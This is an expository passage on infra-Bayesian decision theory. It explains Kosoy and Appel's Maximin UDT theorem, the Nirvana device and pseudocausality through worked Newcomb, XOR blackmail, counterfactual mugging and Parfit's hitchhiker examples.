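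An agent seldom has to be this ignorant, though. It can assign prior probabilities to several belief functions and average their worst-case values. Suppose it gives probability w to a predictor that errs at most 1% of the time, and the remaining probability to a predictor about which it knows nothing. One-boxing is then worth w × $990,000, while two-boxing is worth $1,000 under both hypotheses. The agent therefore one-boxes if w is greater than about 0.00101, or slightly more than one in a thousand. The threshold is this low because, under complete ignorance, the worst case for one-boxing is only $1,000 below the worst case for two-boxing.

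### A theorem for policy-dependent environments

The opaque game has only two policies and one moment of choice. Kosoy and Appel proved a general result, which they call Maximin UDT after updateless decision theory, for problems that may go on forever and in which the agent may learn along the way. The result concerns policy-dependent environments, where the probability of the next observation may depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on the acts and observations so far, which are all that matter in an ordinary environment. This allows the environment to contain a predictor.

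Take a set S of such environments. For each policy π, collect the distributions over histories that π would produce in the various members of S, each with weight 1 and constant 0. According to the theorem, one can always complete this collection into a belief function Θ that meets all the conditions, as long as the members of S satisfy a continuity requirement. The theorem also states that for every utility function U, the best policies according to Θ are exactly the best policies according to S:

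the π that maximise [ min over ν in S of E(U; π, ν) ] = the π that maximise [ worst-case value of Θ(π) ]

(Strictly, the minimum over S is a greatest lower bound, since an infinite set may have no worst member.)

The ranking survives because neither completing the collection nor rescaling the function changes the order of the policies. Completing the collection adds mixtures, limits and members that are at least as good as existing ones. A mixture of two distributions is worth at least as much as the worse of the two, and the other additions can't lower a policy's worst case either. The last step puts the function on its standard scale by multiplying every policy's value by the same positive number and shifting it by the same amount, which preserves their order. The harder part of the proof is showing that the completed object satisfies the conditions.

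The theorem does not require the predictor to be accurate. A policy-dependent environment specifies probabilities for observations, so the predictor's error rate is part of it, and an agent that is unsure of the error rate can include in S one environment for each possible value. If S contains a single environment, the agent chooses as updateless decision theory would. If no environment in S depends on the policy, the agent makes a worst-case choice in ordinary environments.

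The XOR blackmail problem shows how this works when the agent observes something before it acts. In the version in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the agent's house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost the agent $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. The blackmailer sends the letter if either the house has termites or the agent would pay, but not both.

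If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an agent whose policy is to pay gets a letter whenever its house is sound, which is 99% of the time. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets one whenever its house has termites, which is 1% of the time. An evidential agent that has received the letter pays, because among agents that get a letter, only the payers have sound houses. With the belief function, the agent compares whole policies instead. Paying has an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, and refusing has an expected cost of $10,000. The agent should refuse, because a policy of paying brings more letters without making termites less likely.

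If the blackmailer mispredicts the agent with probability ε, refusing still costs $10,000 on average, because a refuser never pays and still has a 1% chance of termites. Paying costs an average of $10,000 plus $1,000 times the probability of receiving a letter, which is now 0.99 × (1 − ε) + 0.01 × ε. At ε = 0.1, the total is $10,892. Refusing costs less for every ε from 0 to 1, so the agent doesn't need to assume any limit on the blackmailer's error rate. It does need to assume a limit in the opaque Newcomb game, where one-boxing earns more than two-boxing only if the predictor predicts correctly often enough.

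The theorem assumes that the agent already has the right set S. Kosoy and Appel admit that solving decision problems this way is, in a sense, cheating, and they are more interested in whether an agent could learn the right description by facing the problem repeatedly.

### How far ahead the predictor may look

The continuity requirement limits how much the distant future of the agent's policy can matter now. For every positive tolerance, there must be a number of rounds n such that any two policies that agree for the first n rounds give probabilities for what happens now that differ by no more than the tolerance. The same n must work for every environment in S. If S is finite and each environment meets the requirement separately, the largest of their individual values of n works for all of them.

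Suppose the agent plays the opaque game repeatedly, and before each round the predictor fills the box only if it expects the agent to one-box in the next 100 rounds. This predictor is allowed, because a change in what the agent would do in round 1,000,000 can make no difference until about round 999,900. A predictor that fills the box only if it expects the agent to one-box forever is not allowed, because two policies could agree for the first billion rounds and differ only in the next one, yet the box would be full today for one and empty for the other.

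A predictor may examine the entire policy as long as its distant parts have little influence. For example, it could fill the box with a probability that depends on every future round, with a weight of one half on the next round, a quarter on the round after that, and so on. Changing the policy twenty rounds ahead would then alter today's probability by about one millionth.

Adding an error rate does not make a predictor that looks ahead forever meet the requirement. If it acts on the wrong forecast 1% of the time, a single lapse by the agent in the distant future still changes the probability of a full box today from 0.99 to 0.01. It would help if the forecast became less sensitive to the agent's choices the further away they are. Most real forecasters are probably like this, so the requirement does not seem demanding for them.

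The requirement that a single n must work for all of S is easier to violate. Suppose the agent knows that the predictor looks a fixed number of rounds ahead but has no idea how many. S then contains a predictor for every number of rounds. Each is acceptable alone, but no single n works for all of them, so the theorem does not apply. If the agent can put any upper limit on the number of rounds, even a million, the theorem applies again.

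Kosoy and Appel need continuity to prove that a best policy exists. Without it, suppose a predictor that makes no mistakes pays the agent today according to when the agent will first take both boxes, and there is no other money in the game. If that will happen in round n, the agent gets $1,000,000 × (1 − 1/n), and if it will never happen, the agent gets nothing. An agent that plans to take both boxes in round 10 gets $900,000, but it would get more by waiting until round 11. Whatever round it chooses, a later one pays more, and waiting forever pays nothing, so the agent has no best policy.

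### Why ordinary environments are still wanted

An agent can therefore represent a fallible predictor directly, by including the errors in the distributions it assigns to each policy. Choosing by the worst case then leads to sensible decisions, provided the agent can put some limit on the errors wherever its better policy depends on a correct forecast. In the opaque game, the limit can be as loose as 99.8%. This representation involves no mispredictions, meaning mismatches inside a hypothesis.

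Even so, Kosoy and Appel put a good deal of work into turning belief functions back into sets of ordinary environments. One practical reason is that a belief function has an entry for each complete policy, and the number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of rounds. In the transparent game, the agent sees either a full box or an empty one in each round. Over three rounds, there are 14 situations in which it might have to act, with two acts available in each, so there are 16,384 policies. Over ten rounds, there are 2,046 situations, and the number of policies has 616 digits, which is too many for any agent to work through.

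Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, avoids the list by working one step at a time. As Aryal and colleagues explain, it usually assumes that the environment responds to the agent's current situation and latest act. The agent can then learn from experience how the environment responds and reuse that knowledge in similar situations. This assumption fails when the environment responds to the agent's whole policy, because what the agent sees after an act may then depend on what it would have done in situations it never reached. Appel has argued that putting a problem in step-by-step form gives researchers a much better chance of finding a practical algorithm, while conceding that some problems lose something in the conversion.

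The conversion has to reproduce a predictor's response to the policy using environments that do not depend on the policy. Kosoy and Appel do this by making many copies of the policy-dependent environment, each with a different policy hard-coded as the one the predictor assumes. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* does much the same by including the assumed policy and the observations so far in the hidden state of the world.

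For the opaque game with a perfect predictor, this brings back the two hypotheses "full" and "empty", now as environments. In either one, the agent can act against the written-in policy. The outcomes of $0 and $1,001,000, which the belief function had left out, are therefore possible again, and the worst-case agent goes back to taking both boxes. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by giving the agent an imaginary reward, which they call Nirvana, when it acts against the written-in policy.

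## How worst-case reasoning rules out a wrong prediction

Kosoy and Appel's set contains one copy of the policy-dependent environment ν for each possible policy π′. The copy ν(π′) has π′ written in, so its predictor fills or empties the boxes as it would for an agent that follows π′, whatever the real agent does.

As soon as the real agent departs from π′, the history ends in Nirvana, which carries infinite reward in Kosoy and Appel's first version.

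### Murphy's choice of environment

Suppose the agent is evaluating a policy π, and Murphy looks for the environment in which π does worst. In ν(π), the agent always acts as the written-in policy says, so it never reaches Nirvana and gets whatever ν gives to an agent with policy π. In any other environment ν(π′), the agent may at some point act against π′. If this has any positive probability, however small, the expected reward is infinite, and Murphy will not pick that environment. So long as every mismatch has some chance of coming to light (in some games it has none), the worst case is an accurate prediction:

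min over π′ of E(U; π, ν(π′)) = E(U; π, ν)

The agent therefore ranks its policies exactly as it would if it used the policy-dependent environment directly. The forecast depends on the agent's policy because Murphy chooses the environment after seeing the policy, even though no environment in the set responds to the policy itself.

The opaque game has two policies, so the set contains two environments.

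| Written-in policy | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing (box full) | $1,000,000 | Nirvana, instead of $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing (box empty) | Nirvana, instead of $0 | $1,000 |
| **Worst case** | **$1,000,000** | **$1,000** |

The agent takes one box because Nirvana has replaced the $0 that used to be the worst case for one-boxing. Nirvana has also replaced the $1,001,000 outcome for two-boxing, but this doesn't affect the choice because that outcome was never the worst case.

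Both mispredictions are still in the set. The agent has not concluded that the predictor is infallible. Nor has it given mispredictions a probability of zero, because it assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. It evaluates each policy by its worst case, and a misprediction is never the worst case. For the same reason, the agent doesn't hope for Nirvana. Kosoy and Appel require that Murphy always be able to keep the agent out of Nirvana, whatever its policy. Otherwise some policy would have an infinite worst case, and the agent would choose it regardless of anything else at stake.

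This requirement is why the set needs an environment for every policy. Suppose someone describing the opaque game is sure that the agent will one-box, and includes only the environment with one-boxing written in. The agent then compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with Nirvana for two-boxing, and takes both boxes to get a reward that doesn't exist. If the set also includes the environment with two-boxing written in, Murphy can limit a two-boxer to $1,000.

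A predictor with a known error rate needs no special treatment. If the error rate ε is 0.01, the environment with one-boxing written in contains a full box with probability 0.99 and an empty one with probability 0.01. Nirvana rules out only environments whose written-in policy differs from the agent's. A one-boxer who finds the box empty has followed the written-in policy, so it does not go to Nirvana, and the empty box still counts toward its expected payoff. The worst-case expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as with the belief function.

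Kosoy and Appel also restrict the agent to deterministic policies, because an infinite Nirvana gives the wrong result if the agent can randomise. An agent that tosses a coin to decide how many boxes to take has an even chance of acting against either written-in policy. Half of an infinite reward is still infinite, so this agent would seem to do better than any deterministic agent. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat the coin as part of the environment. A plan to use a random device, observe the result and act on it then counts as one deterministic policy. They think this is also more realistic, since a real random device may be biased, or a predictor may be able to read it.

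### When a mismatch is a contradiction

*Formalizing Newcombian problems*, a later infra-Bayesian work, drops the imaginary reward and treats acting against the written-in policy as a logical contradiction. If a perfect predictor predicted that the agent would one-box, the agent two-boxes in no possible course of events, so the probability of its doing so disappears from the calculation.

Ordinary probabilities must add up to 1, so this version uses a more general object. A contribution on a finite set of outcomes X is a function θ that gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, with a total of at most 1:

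Σ θ(x) ≤ 1

A probability distribution is a contribution whose total is exactly 1. If a contribution's total is less than 1, the missing amount is the probability of a contradiction.

This version also works with losses instead of utilities. The best outcome has a loss of 0 and the worst a loss of 1, and each policy π has a set Θ(π) of contributions. Murphy picks the contribution with the greatest expected loss, and the agent picks the policy for which this greatest loss is smallest:

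min over π of [ max over θ in Θ(π) of Σ θ(x) L(x) ]

For technical convenience, the sets are closed and convex, and a set that contains a contribution also contains every smaller one. Such a set is called a supracontribution. The smaller contributions can't raise the expected loss, so they never affect the choice.

A game moves through a series of states. Each state records a written-in policy π′ and the observations so far, h. At the start, the written-in policy could be any policy at all, and Murphy may choose it. What happens after the agent takes an act a depends on a transition rule with three cases:

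- If a is what π′ prescribes after h, the game continues. The written-in policy stays the same, and the next observation has the probabilities that the problem gives it for an agent with policy π′.
- If a is not what π′ prescribes, the only contribution available is the one that gives every next state zero. All the probability on that branch disappears.
- If the round is over, a new round begins, and the written-in policy could again be any policy.

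In the opaque game, a payoff of $1,000,000 has a loss of 0 and a payoff of $1,000 has a loss of 1. The outcomes of $0 and $1,001,000 never occur, so they need no assigned loss. If the agent one-boxes, its expected loss is 0 when one-boxing is written in, and also 0 when two-boxing is written in, because all the probability then disappears. If the agent two-boxes, its expected loss is 0 when one-boxing is written in, for the same reason, and 1 when two-boxing is written in. The greatest expected loss is 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

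Missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so it counts the same as the best possible outcome. The equivalence with Nirvana is exact. If utility is U = 1 − L, then

1 − Σ θ(x) L(x) = Σ θ(x) U(x) + (1 − Σ θ(x))

The last term is the missing probability multiplied by a utility of 1. An agent that minimises its loss and drops contradictory branches therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises utility and receives the highest possible utility in those branches. This is a finite Nirvana, and in some games it matters that the utility is finite.

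### Blackmail and missing probability

In the opaque game, contributions take their simplest form: either all of the probability survives or none of it does. In XOR blackmail, where the chance of termites is again 1%, part of it survives. Losses are scaled so that no cost is 0, paying the blackmailer's $1,000 is 0.001, and the $1,000,000 of termite damage is 1.

Take first an agent whose policy is to pay. If paying is written in, the letter arrives whenever the house is sound, so the agent has a 0.99 chance of paying $1,000 and a 0.01 chance of termites without a letter. Its expected loss is

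0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099

If the written-in policy is to refuse, the letter arrives only when the house has termites. With probability 0.99 the house is sound, no letter comes and the loss is 0. With probability 0.01 the house has termites, the letter comes and the agent pays. Paying contradicts the written-in policy, so this branch disappears. The remaining contribution has a total probability of 0.99 and an expected loss of 0.

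Now suppose the agent's policy is to refuse. If refusing is written in, the agent has a 0.99 chance of neither a letter nor termites and a 0.01 chance of both, so its expected loss is 0.01. If paying is written in, a letter comes with probability 0.99 and the agent refuses to pay, which contradicts the written-in policy, so this 0.99 is removed. The other 0.01, with termites and no letter, remains because the agent has no chance to act against the written-in policy.

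| Written-in policy | Agent pays | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.01099 (nothing missing) | 0.01 (0.99 missing) |
| Refuse | 0 (0.01 missing) | 0.01 (nothing missing) |
| **Greatest loss** | **0.01099** | **0.01** |

The agent refuses. In money, the two losses are the $10,990 and $10,000 that a direct comparison of policies gives.

For the refuser, the misprediction and the accurate prediction are equally bad, at 0.01 each. So with a finite Nirvana, a misprediction can tie for the worst case, but this is harmless because a tie doesn't change the policy's value.

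Refusing would also be the better policy if no probability disappeared. A payer wrongly taken for a refuser would then pay $1,000 on top of the termite damage 1% of the time, for an expected loss of $10,010, and its worst case would still be an expected loss of $10,990. A refuser would lose $10,000 on average whatever the blackmailer assumed. Causal decision theory therefore gets XOR blackmail right without any special device, so the example does not prove that the device is needed.

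Counterfactual mugging is a better test. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* gives a version in which the agent can pay $100 on heads, and receives $10,000 on tails if it would have paid on heads. Losing $100 has a loss of 1, getting nothing has a loss of about 0.990, and getting $10,000 has a loss of 0. If the predictor is right, the expected loss is 0.5 for a policy of paying and 0.990 for a policy of refusing. If the predictor mistakes a payer for a refuser, the agent gets nothing on tails, so the error costs it $10,000. But on heads the agent pays, which contradicts the prediction, so that half of the probability drops out of the calculation. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495, just under the 0.5 for an accurate prediction. The worst case for paying is therefore still 0.5, and the agent pays. If the heads branch had stayed in the calculation, the mispredicted payer's expected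 loss would have been 0.995, slightly above the worst case for refusing, and the agent would have refused.

The infra-Bayesian agent can choose differently from an evidential agent that gives no credence to worlds where the predictor is wrong. The two agree in the opaque game, but in XOR blackmail, an evidential agent that has received the letter pays, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent refuses. They differ because the infra-Bayesian agent evaluates policies, while the evidential agent evaluates acts after seeing the evidence. Nirvana doesn't cause this difference, since an evidential agent that chose its whole policy before any letter arrived would also refuse.

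### Is Nirvana an ad hoc device?

Some critics consider Nirvana artificial because it adds an outcome to the problem only so that the agent can ignore it. They think this can give the false impression that the theory has solved something. They would be more impressed if the infinite reward followed from the theory's own principles.

In later work, Appel tries to show that it does follow, using a distinction between third-person and first-person hypotheses. A third-person hypothesis describes the world as a whole, for instance as a set of distributions over complete histories of acts and observations, without treating the agent's choice specially. A first-person hypothesis specifies what the agent will experience under each policy it might adopt. An agent must convert a third-person hypothesis into a first-person one before it can decide what to do.

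The obvious way to find out what happens under a policy π is to update each distribution in the set by discarding the histories that π could not produce. As in other updates on a set, the agent does not scale the remaining probabilities in each distribution back up to a total of 1, but it must assign some value to the discarded histories.

Suppose the set has two members, which gave the event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and under either one the agent would get a utility of 0.5 if the event occurred. The discarded part could count as a utility of 0 or as the maximum of 1.

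| Value of the discarded part | Member that gave the event 0.2 | Member that gave the event 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

If the discarded part is valued at 0, Murphy picks the member that gave the event a low probability, so the agent relies on the distribution that predicted worst. If it is valued at 1, Murphy picks the member that predicted best, which is clearly preferable. Valuing the discarded part at 1 means that the agent gets the highest possible utility in any history that its policy could not produce. This is the Nirvana assumption, and here it results from trying to update sensibly.

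Appel reaches the same result by starting from contradictions. Combining two hypotheses means keeping only the distributions that belong to both. If the hypotheses contradict each other, no distributions are left. The greatest lower bound of an empty set of numbers is infinity by convention, since every number is a lower bound for it. A worst-case agent therefore gives a contradiction infinite value, or a value of 1 if utilities can't exceed 1. Replacing the contradiction with a state called Nirvana, which the agent values just as highly, is enough to get back to ordinary environments.

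This goes a long way towards meeting the objection, but one choice remains. When the agent updates on an observation, the constant b is the actual value of the discarded branches, not the maximum. Appel treats the agent's own policy differently, on the ground that someone who has decided on one course stops caring what would have happened on another. That is a reasonable assumption about what the agent cares about, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of updating.

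A related complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the construction only returns what was put into it. The agent one-boxes because the environments pair a one-boxing agent with a full box and Nirvana rules out the other pairings. The complaint seems correct, because Kosoy and Appel start with an environment that depends on the policy, and the construction reproduces that dependence using only ordinary environments. A causal theorist who denies that the box's contents should vary with the policy under consideration would reject this starting point, and the derivation of Nirvana gives them no reason to accept it. The construction may be a good method of translation, but it is not an argument for one-boxing.

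The derived version of Nirvana also has a side effect, which Appel illustrates with a puzzle about cosmic rays. An agent can go left for a utility of 0.4 or right for 0.5. Very occasionally, a cosmic ray flips its decision and damages it, which gives a utility of 0. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, and thinks that it will go right only if a cosmic ray flips its decision. An evidential agent then expects a utility of 0 if it goes right, so it goes left, which confirms its belief that it would.

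If the infra-Bayesian agent holds this belief as a single distribution, it makes the opposite mistake. Going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006. Going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999, all of it from the discarded part. The agent goes right because it was almost certain that it would go left. Right happens to be the better path here, but an agent that reasoned this way about launching nuclear weapons would have a strong incentive to launch them because it was confident that it wouldn't.

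Appel's remedy is to leave the agent's choice open by including two distributions in the set, one in which the agent almost certainly goes left and one in which it almost certainly goes right. Each includes a 0.001 chance that a ray reverses the decision. Left is now worth 0.4006 at worst, and right is worth 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005 at worst, so the agent has a sensible reason to go right. More generally, a hypothesis shouldn't predict the agent's own choice. For any act the agent might take, the set should contain a distribution under which that act is likely and has its real consequences. The distributions with written-in policies meet this condition from the start, because the set includes one for every policy.

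### Does it depend on pessimism?

Nirvana works because Murphy chooses whatever is worst for the agent. It might seem useless for an agent that handles uncertainty in some other way. For example, an agent that assumed the best about whatever it didn't know would expect to be mispredicted and go to Nirvana whichever policy it chose, so it would have no reason to prefer one policy to another.

Appel answers that best-case choice needs the opposite of Nirvana, an infinite penalty for acting against the written-in policy. The agent now judges each policy by the most favourable environment in the set. In the opaque game, it values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000, since either sum is better than the penalty, so it takes one box, as before. The penalty doesn't work with the worst-case rule, because a worst-case agent would expect to be mispredicted and punished whatever it did,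 and would rate all its policies equally bad.

So pessimism itself isn't essential, but the reply covers only the two extremes. An agent that averages over the written-in policies can't use either device reliably. Suppose it assigns probability 0.9 to the environment with one-boxing written in and 0.1 to the other, and Nirvana is worth $2,000,000. One-boxing is then worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $2,000,000 = $1,100,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.9 × $2,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $1,800,100, so the agent takes both boxes in the hope of proving the predictor wrong. An infinite Nirvana would make both policies infinitely good. The agent can still average across separate hypotheses if it first finds the worst case within each.

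If best-case choice can reproduce the same decisions, the preference for worst-case choice needs its own defence. Risk aversion doesn't seem to provide one, since people's dislike of risk looks rather different from always assuming the worst, and nothing in the opaque game depends on it. Kosoy defends worst-case choice by what it guarantees to an agent that can learn which of its hypotheses hold. If one of them is true of the world, the agent will in the long run do at least as well as the minimum that hypothesis implies, even if the hypothesis leaves most of the world undescribed. A best-case agent has only an upper limit on how well things might go, and can fall short of it by any amount.

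## What the fairness condition requires

Nirvana makes an accurate prediction the worst case only in games where a wrong prediction has some chance of being exposed. Appel treats this as a fairness condition. Informally, it requires that if the predictor is wrong about what the agent would do in some situation, the agent has a real chance of entering that situation and proving the predictor wrong.

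The opaque game and XOR blackmail both give the agent a chance to expose the predictor's mistake. A one-boxer whom the predictor took for a two-boxer is certain to expose it, and a refuser whom the blackmailer took for a payer exposes it 99% of the time. The probability required depends on how much Nirvana is worth. If Nirvana is infinite, any probability above zero is enough, so the condition fails most clearly in games where the agent has no chance of exposing a mistake.

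### Errors that never come to light

An agent can contradict the policy π′ that a predictor assumes it follows only in situations the agent actually reaches. Suppose the agent's real policy π differs from π′ only in situations that never arise when the predictor assumes π′. The agent then sees and does what a follower of π′ would, and gets the same payoff. The forecast is wrong about the agent's policy and determines its payoff, but the agent's actions never contradict it.

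Murphy can therefore pass π off as π′. With an infinite Nirvana, the worst case is

worst-case value of π = min of E(U; π′, ν) over every π′ that π never contradicts in ν(π′)

The policy π is always on this list, because it never contradicts itself. If no policy on the list is worse than π, the worst case is an accurate prediction and π gets its proper value. Otherwise, π gets only the value of the worst policy on the list.

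Errors of this kind don't show up in a predictor's record either. A predictor in the transparent game might assume that everyone would take both boxes on seeing the million. It would then never put the million in, so nobody would see a full box and no choice would contradict its prediction. It could be wrong about most people and still have no recorded errors. In the opaque game, the first person to take only one box would reveal the mistake.

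### The transparent game with a perfect predictor

The standard example of a problem that fails the condition is the transparent game with a perfect predictor, which puts in the million if and only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing a full box. There are four policies, so the set contains four environments, one for each policy. The loss is 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. The table gives the expected loss for each combination of written-in policy and real policy. "Contradiction" marks the cells in which the agent acts against the written-in policy, which makes the total probability 0 and therefore the expected loss 0.

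| Written-in policy | Agent: always one-box | Agent: one-box only if full | Agent: one-box only if empty | Agent: always two-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box (box full) | 0 | 0 | contradiction | contradiction |
| One-box only if full (box full) | 0 | 0 | contradiction | contradiction |
| One-box only if empty (box empty) | 1 | contradiction | 1 | contradiction |
| Always two-box (box empty) | contradiction | 0.999 | contradiction | 0.999 |
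| **Greatest loss in the translation** | **1** | **0.999** | **1** | **0.999** |
| **Loss in the original game** | **0** | **0** | **1** | **0.999** |

If Murphy sets the prediction to "always two-box", an agent that would one-box only if the box were full gets $1,000 instead of the million. To prove the prediction wrong, the agent would have to see a full box and leave the $1,000, but that prediction keeps the box empty.

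An agent that always one-boxes does even worse in the translation and gets nothing. It contradicts "always two-box" as soon as it leaves the $1,000 beside an empty box, but Murphy can instead write in "one-box only if empty". That policy also leads to an empty box, and this agent never contradicts it.

So the two best policies in the original game, each with a loss of 0, have losses of 0.999 and 1 in the translation. The most any policy can guarantee is $1,000, and "one-box only if full" ties with "always two-box". A larger Nirvana reward would not help, because in every cell of the table either all of the probability disappears or none of it does, and the cells that cause these losses have zero probability of Nirvana.

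The slightest doubt about the game can break the tie in favor of "always two-box", although an agent that happened to settle on "one-box only if full" would still collect the million from a predictor that really was perfect. Suppose the agent gives probability w to the hypothesis that the box is full whatever its policy. Under this hypothesis, "always two-box" earns $1,001,000 and "one-box only if full" earns $1,000,000. Under the translated game, each is worth $1,000, so "always two-box" is ahead by w × $1,000, however small w is. If the agent used the belief function of the original game instead, "one-box only if full" would be worth $1,000,000 under both hypotheses and would be ahead as long as w was below 0.999.

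### Parfit's hitchhiker

A problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit fails in the same way. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a lift to the city if it will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine once they arrive. Being left in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she can predict whether the agent would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares make her predictions 99% accurate, but here we assume she is never wrong.

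| Written-in policy | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pay (driver takes the agent) | −$1,000 | Nirvana |
| Refuse (driver leaves the agent) | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| **Worst case in the translation** | **−$1,000,000** | **−$1,000,000** |
| **Value in the original game** | **−$1,000** | **−$1,000,000** |

If the driver mistakes an honest agent for a cheat, the agent dies in the desert. It never makes a decision there, so it cannot show that she misjudged it. The translated problem gives the agent no reason to be honest.

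Yudkowsky and Soares regard Parfit's hitchhiker as the same problem as transparent Newcomb. In each, the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 if and only if the other party expects it to give up $1,000 afterwards. They observe that many people would pay the driver but take both full boxes. They suspect that people answer differently because the hitchhiker story makes death in the desert vivid and cheating a rescuer seems immoral, while transparent Newcomb draws attention to the untouched money.

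Whether the translation's verdict is a fault depends on whether one judges single choices or whole policies. Causal and evidential agents both keep the $1,000 once they are in the city, just as they take both boxes in the transparent game. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that either agent would bind itself to pay if it could do so before the driver decided. They think an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act, without needing to be bound. This seems a persuasive reason to judge whole policies, as Kosoy and Appel also do. By that standard, the translation gets both problems wrong.

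A belief function can represent the problem with a perfect driver. It assigns a single distribution to each choice. If the agent pays, it reaches the city and is $1,000 poorer, and if it refuses, it dies. The agent therefore pays. Appel accepts this belief function as a good description of the problem, but no set of ordinary environments is equivalent to it.

### A transparent game that passes

Perfect prediction and transparent boxes don't by themselves cause the failure. Suppose the rule were instead that the predictor leaves the box empty if and only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. Then only the agent's behaviour in front of an empty box would count.

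An agent that would one-box on seeing an empty box always finds the million instead, and can then take the other $1,000 without penalty. The best policy is therefore "one-box only if empty", which was the worst under the other rule. Let the loss be 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000 and 1 for $1,000.

| Policy | What the agent gets | Loss in the original game | Greatest loss in the translation |
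|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One-box only if empty | $1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The translation leaves all four losses unchanged. Suppose the predictor wrongly expects the best agent to take both boxes if it sees that one is empty. The predictor then leaves the box empty, so the agent faces the situation the prediction was about. The agent takes only the empty box, which contradicts the prediction.

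Some mistakes in this game stay hidden. If "always one-box" is written in as the prediction, an agent that would one-box only if the box were full finds the million, takes only that box, and never reveals what it would have done with an empty one. But this mistake earns the agent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, so Murphy would not choose it. The informal condition is therefore a little stricter than it needs to be, because a hidden mistake matters only if it leaves the agent worse off.

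### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging passes too. The coin gives every agent an even chance of facing the request for $100, whatever Omega thinks of it. In the version with a $10,000 prize, the expected losses are:

| Written-in policy | Agent pays | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 (nothing missing) | 0 (0.5 missing) |
| Refuse | 0.495 (0.5 missing) | 0.990 (nothing missing) |
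| **Greatest loss** | **0.5** | **0.990** |

Each policy does worst when Omega predicts it correctly, so the translation preserves the values of the original game, and the agent pays.

The result requires Omega to ask for payment on heads even when it expects a refusal. If Omega doesn't ask in that case, payers still earn $4,950 on average and refusers still earn nothing when Omega predicts correctly. But a payer whom Omega mistakes for a refuser now gets no request on heads and no money on tails, so it can't show that it would have paid. Its expected loss is 0.990, the same as a refuser's, so the two policies tie and the agent no longer has a reason to pay.

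To determine whether a game meets the fairness condition, one therefore has to know both what each policy earns when the predictor is accurate and which situations a mistaken forecast would lead to.

### A rule of thumb and its limits

Appel's rule of thumb is that games with perfect predictors cause trouble if the agent has to make a good situation worse to make it possible, but not if the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising.

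The rule works because a mistaken prediction affects which situation the agent faces. If an agent would pay the driver but she doesn't believe it, the agent never reaches the situation in which it could have paid. By contrast, when the predictor doubts that an agent would leave $1,000 beside an empty box, it leaves the box empty, and the agent can then prove it wrong by leaving the $1,000.

The rule also gives the right answer for a blackmail problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information about the agent, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She is a perfect predictor and runs the program only if she expects the agent to pay. Once a demand has arrived, refusing costs the agent far more than paying, but an agent who would refuse never receives a demand.

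| Written-in policy | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pay (demand arrives) | −$1,000 | Nirvana |
| Refuse (no demand) | $0 | $0 |
| **Worst case** | **−$1,000** | **$0** |

These are also the values in the original game, so the translated agent refuses. When the blackmailer mistakes a payer for a refuser, the payer never reveals the mistake but saves $1,000 because of it.

The rule doesn't apply to games such as the opaque game and ordinary counterfactual mugging, where the agent's policy doesn't affect whether it reaches the decision. In the version where Omega asks only those it expects to pay, the request is bad news, since the agent can only lose $100 by granting it. Paying would make a bad situation worse, as in the blackmail problem, yet this game fails the condition. Whether the situation is good or bad matters less than whether a mistake that harms the agent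 also keeps it from reaching the decision.

### Two definitions of pseudocausality

Infra-Bayesian writers call the formal version of the fairness condition pseudocausality, and there are two definitions of it. The one that Kosoy and Appel gave in 2020 applies to belief functions. Write C(π) for the set of histories in which every act is what π prescribes, whatever the observations, and supp(μ) for the set of histories to which μ gives a positive probability. A belief function Θ is pseudocausal if, for all policies π and π′,

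if (λμ, b) is in Θ(π) and supp(μ) ⊆ C(π′), then (λμ, b) is in Θ(π′)

An ordinary environment responds only to the agent's actions. If π and π′ act alike in every situation that an environment can produce under π, that environment must produce the same distribution under both. Any set of ordinary environments has this property, and discarding the outcomes that contain Nirvana preserves it.

Perfect transparent Newcomb does not meet the fairness condition. The belief function assigns to "always two-box" the history in which the agent sees that the big box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent that one-boxes only if the big box is full could produce the same history, because it also takes both boxes when the big one is empty. The condition therefore requires that agent's set to include this history, but the set contains only the history in which the agent sees a full box and gets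 $1,000,000. Adding the missing history would satisfy the condition but lower the agent's worst case to $1,000, as the translation did.

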